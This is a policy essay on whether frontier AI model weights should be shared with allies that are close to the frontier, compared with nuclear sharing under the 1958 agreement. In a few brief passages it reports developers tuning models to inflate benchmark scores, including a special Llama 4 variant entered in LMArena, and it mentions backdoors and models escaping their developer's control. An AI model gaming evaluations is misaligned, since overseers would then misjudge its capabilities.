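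Britain's claim is much weaker on self-sufficiency. If Google closed the London office, Britain would still have many of the people, but probably not the weights, the data or most of the chips. It was in a similar position in 1946. Its scientists had come home from Los Alamos with a great deal of knowledge, but it needed another six years to test a bomb. Skilled staff are good evidence that a country could catch up, but they don't make it a near-peer today. A rule written for countries would also have to specify whether letting Google's London staff use the weights counts as a transfer to Britain.

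A developer can also catch up by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. The resulting model may score well even though the developer could not have reached that score without the stronger model. Ahmed reports that Chinese developers face a crackdown on distillation as well as export controls on chips, and may fall up to nine months behind. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

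If the lag does grow, that would suggest that some of their earlier closeness depended on distillation, though the chip controls could have the same effect. Chinese developers have also contributed original ideas, including DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of fewer chips. It makes sense to judge a developer as one would judge a country with a stolen bomb design, by what it can do now without the source it copied from. A threshold based on scores doesn't measure this, and it makes distillation an easy way to qualify. Qualifying this way would also be harder to expose than the nuclear bluffs of the 1950s, since the model can do what its scores suggest.

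In the extreme case, a thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the best scores in the world and no lag, but might still not know how to train the next model. Such a theft could well happen. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Keeping out a government's best hackers would take the highest levels.

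Only the self-sufficiency test gives a reasonable answer here. The thief should not count as a near-peer, because stealing a model is not evidence of its own ability. But since it already has the weights, refusing to share with it would matter only for training methods and later models.

### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Writers disagree about how much nuclear history can teach about AI. The critics whom Hatz reviews object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single kind of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies play a large part in it, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. They add that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts that the two fields differ in many ways but argues that comparing them is still useful, because we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and because old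 proposals can make ambitious new ones seem less strange. This is a good reason to study the 1958 condition, but not necessarily to copy it.

The most important difference between model weights and a bomb design is that even a beginner can copy weights and use them at once. A country with no AI developer could run a frontier model on the day it received the weights, if it had enough chips and a few competent engineers.

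Such a country could already download the best open-weight model, which in 2026 was on average about four months behind the best closed one. France could do the same and ignore its own developer. For anyone who only wants to use a frontier model, the gain from receiving the weights is therefore about the same whether or not the country has a developer like Mistral. This removes much of the reason for a near-peer rule on weights, since the rule is based on the assumption that beginners would gain much more than countries that are already close. The case for such a rule is stronger for training methods, because only skilled developers can make much use of them. It would also be stronger for weights if the best open-weight models fell far behind. Moonshot, for one, had not published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Le Fil IA reported on the new index in October.

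The frontier also moves too quickly for the 1958 procedure. Kimi K3 was within three points of the leading American model in July, but by October the best Chinese open-weight models were 12 points behind, partly because of revisions to the index. The Act normally gave Congress sixty days to consider an agreement, half the length of a four-month lag. An AI developer could qualify in spring and no longer qualify by autumn, so its status, unlike Britain's, would need regular review.

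Companies own AI models, whereas in 1958 the American government controlled both nuclear materials and weapon secrets. An American president would need the company's consent or a new law to offer an ally the weights of a model that belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies can also publish weights that a government might want to protect. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, and no guarantee of security can make them secret again.

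Test scores depend heavily on who chooses the tests. The yield of a nuclear explosion does not change when the measuring method does, but the revision of 27 October lowered the scores of a dozen AI models by a quarter or more. The scores may have fallen because some developers had trained their models to do well on public tests. If so, the private tests are more trustworthy, but every near-peer decision based on the old version would have been wrong.

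Comparing scores carelessly across versions can badly mislead. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, noted in August that a small Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anyone who compared that with Large 4's score of 38 in October would conclude that a model with 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers) was far ahead of one with a trillion. Different summaries of the same race can also give different impressions. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and described it as largely closed. That may not contradict a lag of several months, because a small difference in score can take months to make up, but a minister who saw only one of the two figures might decide differently depending on which it was.

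The nuclear comparison is strongest for chips, which are physical and scarce. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, and parts of the AI supply chain are even more concentrated. Large data centres are also hard to hide. These features are the best argument for borrowing from nuclear policy, but the argument depends on computing power continuing to drive progress. Belfield concedes that it would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers found good ways to train models across scattered sites.

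China's record gives some reason for doubt, since its models are only about six and a half months behind with a sixteenth of the computing power. 80,000 Hours credits much of this to American help. If that is right, computing power still matters a lot, and China would fall further behind without American chips. If Chinese developers have instead learned to manage with far fewer chips, counting chips would underestimate how close they are.

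## How a near-peer rule for AI compares with other rules for sharing

A near-peer rule gives a country that wants a frontier model a reason to build a good one of its own first. In AI, the country would also have to keep training better models to stay eligible. Britain met the 1958 condition once and kept its status, but the best AI models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch index, so a country that caught up with the leader and then stopped training would fall outside a 5-point limit in a little over four months.

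### What the threshold would reward

No government is known to offer frontier weights on these terms, so there is no direct evidence of what countries would do to qualify. Contests for other prizes give some idea.

South Korea has held the closest thing to a trial of a near-peer rule. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams to build national AI models, gave them computing power and other support, and set a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The teams had to develop the models themselves. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest search company. Naver's model had scored well enough to stay in, but one component used weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The contest produced several Korean models within months, but also this dispute about copying. The dispute was fairly easy to settle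 because Naver and Alibaba had both published their weights, whereas a foreign government would find it harder to judge a secret model.

Developers also tune their models to do well on specific tests. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and it came second. The publicly released version later ranked about thirtieth. Meta stood to gain little more than publicity, but an ally hoping to receive a frontier model would have a stronger motive to exaggerate, so the sharer would have to run its own private tests on the ally's model.

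In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. If it is true, these companies copied Claude without a near-peer rule to encourage them, and such a rule would give developers a second reason to copy, since it could help them qualify for sharing. If the rule applied only to allies, it would tempt allied developers, who have had less reason to risk a dispute with an American supplier. Developers are less likely to steal a model's weights in order to qualify, because they would then already have the weights.

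We can only guess how much a near-peer rule would add to governments' incentives to build their own AI models. Many already pay for national models because they want jobs, independence or a model that works well in their own language. Many of these governments would probably build models anyway, as Britain and France did with the bomb.

### The cost of a leak

A near-peer's computers may be no harder to break into than anyone else's, and a thief gets the same weights from either. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, a leak gives everyone a capability about four months early. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, defenders lose four months they could have spent repairing them.

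Each extra holder of a model's weights raises the risk that someone will lose them. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. If only the owner has them, the risk is 5 per cent. With five recipients as well, it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, and with eighteen it is about 62 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows why, for this risk, the number of recipients and their security matter more than their skill at building models.

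### A list of trusted countries

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule, which used a list of favoured countries and imposed the first American export controls on model weights. The controls applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let an owner send such weights without a licence to companies based in the listed countries. A company could keep the weights almost anywhere except Macau, China and other countries under an American arms embargo, but the building had to meet set security guidelines.

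The list included eighteen American partners, among them Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan. Ireland and Norway were on it, although neither had a frontier developer. Poland was left off, although it belongs to NATO. Training a better model would not have earned it a place, so it could only lobby Washington. Countries have no reason to race under a list like this, but those left out also have no clear way to get on it.

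The controls also applied to weights outside the United States. They covered models that foreign companies trained on American chips, as well as retrained versions. A French company with a closed model above the threshold would generally have needed American permission to send the model's weights to a company in Brazil.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, never enforced the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and America's partners, it announced that it would not do so. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026, when it also abolished the special category for model weights.

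American policy on chips now relies mainly on lists of countries that the US government distrusts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips sold to China with case-by-case review. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

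That month BIS also restricted chip rental. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about forty countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted from there. Elsewhere the administration wants to sell more. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

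BIS singled out the five countries because of where their chips might end up, and their ability to build models played no part. Better policing might therefore get them off the list. A rule about diversion rewards that kind of effort, though it didn't come first in Malaysia's case. A few days before the rule came out, the country's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

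### A security standard

A sharing rule can depend on how well the recipient protects what it gets. Congress adopted such a rule in December 2023 for AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Australia and Britain could receive much American military technology without individual licences once the State Department certified that their export controls were comparable to America's. In April 2024, just after Australia passed a law against giving controlled technology to foreigners without permission, the department was not yet ready to certify them. It certified both countries in August, and the exemption began on 1 September. The exemption covers only companies and agencies that the governments have approved, and some sensitive technologies still need a licence.

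The prospect of getting American technology probably helped Australia pass its law, which the United States welcomed. Under a security standard, a country that wants to qualify spends money on guards, vetting and enforcement instead of on bigger models.

For AI, the obvious standard is RAND's five security levels for model weights. A sharer could insist on the fourth, which should stop most attacks by a capable government. Belfield thinks companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach it, so this requirement would favour Britain or France over a small ally. The American owner might also fall short of the fourth level. It would then be hard to refuse an ally whose security was no worse than the owner's, even though a second poorly guarded copy would roughly double the risk of theft.

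A security standard would also need an alliance condition, because China may well be able to guard model weights better than most American allies.

### What anyone can already get

Export law has long had a test, called foreign availability, for whether a control still achieves anything. An American exporter can ask the Commerce Department to lift a national security control because buyers can get the item elsewhere. The foreign version must be of comparable quality, buyers must be able to get it, and there must be enough of it to make the American control useless. The government can still keep the control if lifting it would harm national security. The test suits model weights well because copies cost almost nothing, which leaves only the quality of the foreign version to dispute.

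The Diffusion rule used a version of this idea. It left open-weight models uncontrolled, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it also did not control a closed model if training it took fewer calculations than training the most advanced published open-weight model. A company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, twice the basic limit, could export it freely if a developer anywhere published an advanced model trained with 3 × 10²⁶.

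Counting calculations is a crude way to compare models. Chinese developers have got good results from relatively little computing power, so one of them could publish a model as good as the closed one without changing the threshold. The rule also gave exporters a reason to welcome large open models, and it let foreign developers decide when an American control ended. China's leader, Xi Jinping, is keen on open models. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which would give developing nations an alternative to costly Western systems.

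If a recipient leaks weights that it got under an availability rule, the sharer loses almost nothing, but the recipient had not gained much either. This is close to one argument for a near-peer rule, that sharing is safe when it adds little. But under an availability rule the sharer can check how much sharing adds by looking at what anyone can download, whereas under a near-peer rule the sharer has to infer it from the work of the recipient's own laboratories.

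### Hosted access in 2026

In 2026, American developers shared their most sensitive models with foreigners through hosted access and mostly chose the users themselves. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public because of its skill at finding flaws in software. The first users were the American and British governments and about 50 mainly American organisations, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

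In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, citing the *Financial Times*, names Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India, as well as NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Australia's signals intelligence agency said the expansion included the Australian government.

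Anthropic said it had picked partners for whom a successful attack on their software "could be catastrophic". It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*. Partners didn't have to show any skill at building AI, and none of the fourteen named countries has a developer at the frontier. Close ties with the United States probably mattered, since all of those countries except India and Switzerland had been on the Diffusion rule's list.

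The American government then issued an export-control order on 12 June, and Anthropic switched off its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every user, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use such models. Two weeks later they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations. On the same day OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of vetted partners whose details it had given to the authorities.

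OpenAI let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic, however, released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first letting the institute test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The reason is unclear, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Britain's alliance with the United States and the institute's skill were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference.

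A leak harms the owner least under hosted access. Someone who steals a partner's login can use the model and collect its answers for distillation until the owner notices, but can't copy the weights. The main drawback for the ally is the owner's control. A partner with its own copy of Mythos 5 could have kept it running after 12 June.

### A joint allied project

An ally that doesn't want to depend on a login might prefer a share in the project. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. It would start with a pilot and, if that went well, expand. Later it would absorb the members' other frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Allies would join mainly to get the advanced chips they need to train and run such models. Belfield expects frontier training to become too expensive for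 all but the richest companies and states, and he thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single country or a technology company.

Such a project would reward members for contributing money, sites and staff, so they would have less reason to repeat each other's work. Keeping the weights at a few guarded sites would also leave fewer copies to steal. But more people from more countries would learn how to train the models, and any of them could spy for an outside government, as Klaus Fuchs did.

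Members would also have to trust that the arrangement would last. Britain's wartime partnership with the United States did not last, partly because Congress had never approved it. An ally that gave up its own developer to join an AI project would want an agreement that Congress had approved.

Countries outside the group would also object. Hatz reports the criticism that "clubs" of advanced states widen the gap between them and everyone else. She also cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. China could easily see an allied AI project the same way.

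### Safety techniques, even for a rival

A government may be willing to share safety techniques with a country to which it would give nothing else. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. The United States also benefited, because it was the most likely target of an unauthorised Soviet launch.

Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, some of which failed. Ding concluded that sharing complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that American officials had considered giving Pakistan the locks after 2001 but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. The Pakistanis suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch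 to disable their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where one side could plant a backdoor in software the two build together.

Another objection is that a safer weapon is easier to deploy, so a government that trusts the locks on its weapons may keep more of them ready to fire. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, spending on AI safety can increase the danger, because developers then release less mature systems sooner. This is a reason to be careful about sharing techniques that mainly help a developer release its product. The objection is weaker for methods of detecting that a model has escaped its developer's control, because an escaped model would endanger other countries too.

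Some sharing happens without any government's decision. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American researchers have written more AI safety papers with researchers in China than with those in any other country, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in November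 2024 had covered only nuclear weapons.

Testing practices are among the easier things to share, since officials can describe many of them without revealing how a model works. Both governments still compete over other aspects of AI. At Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and disputes over chips and export controls continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

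China's capability is the main reason to hold these talks, because comparing release tests with a country that has no advanced models would achieve little. Being a near-peer is therefore a reason to include a country here, even a rival. A leak would also do little harm, because the sharer has already accepted that its rival will know the technique.

### An ally six months behind asks for weights

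Suppose an American ally asks for the weights of the leading American model, which is closed and came out last month. The best model from the ally's national developer is six months behind that one, and open-weight models are four months behind. The ally was on the Diffusion rule's list. Its data centres could keep out criminal gangs but probably not a foreign government's best hackers.

| Rule | Answer | What decides it |
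|---|---|---|
| Near-peer, 5-point limit | No | Six months is about 7 points |
| Near-peer, 20-point limit | Yes | Six months is about 7 points |
| Trusted countries | Yes, if the building meets the guidelines | The ally is on the list |
| Security standard at RAND's fourth level | Not yet | Its data centres are about one level short |
| Already available | No, but it could have the weights of a model from four months ago | Open-weight models have caught up with the older model only |
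| Hosted access | It may use the model but not hold the weights | The owner accepts it as a user |
| Joint allied project | It may join, and the weights stay at the project's sites | What it can contribute |
| Safety techniques only | Test results and safeguards, but no weights | Whether those reveal anything sensitive |

Only the near-peer rule bases the decision on the ally's own progress, and its result depends on where the sharer drew the line. That progress is also a poor measure of how much the ally would gain from the American weights. The ally can already download an open-weight model about two months ahead of its own, so the American weights would put it four months ahead of what it could otherwise use. A country with no AI developer could download the same open-weight model, so it would also gain four months.

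The ally's reason for wanting the weights also matters. Hosted access would probably be enough for hospitals and tax offices. It would not be enough for secret military networks with no outside connection, and an ally that remembered June 2026 might not want to rely on it for anything vital. The owner could offer to run the model on sealed machines inside the ally's territory, much as the United States kept bombs under its own control on allied soil, but American staff could still switch the model off.

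The rules diverge further once the ally responds to them. If it spends the next year on security instead of training, it may reach RAND's fourth level and get the weights under the security standard, but its own model would by then be 18 months behind, or about 21 points, and would fail even the looser near-peer limit. If it spends the year on training, it may come within 5 points of the leader and pass the stricter limit. It would then get the weights under the near-peer rule even though its data centres would be no safer.
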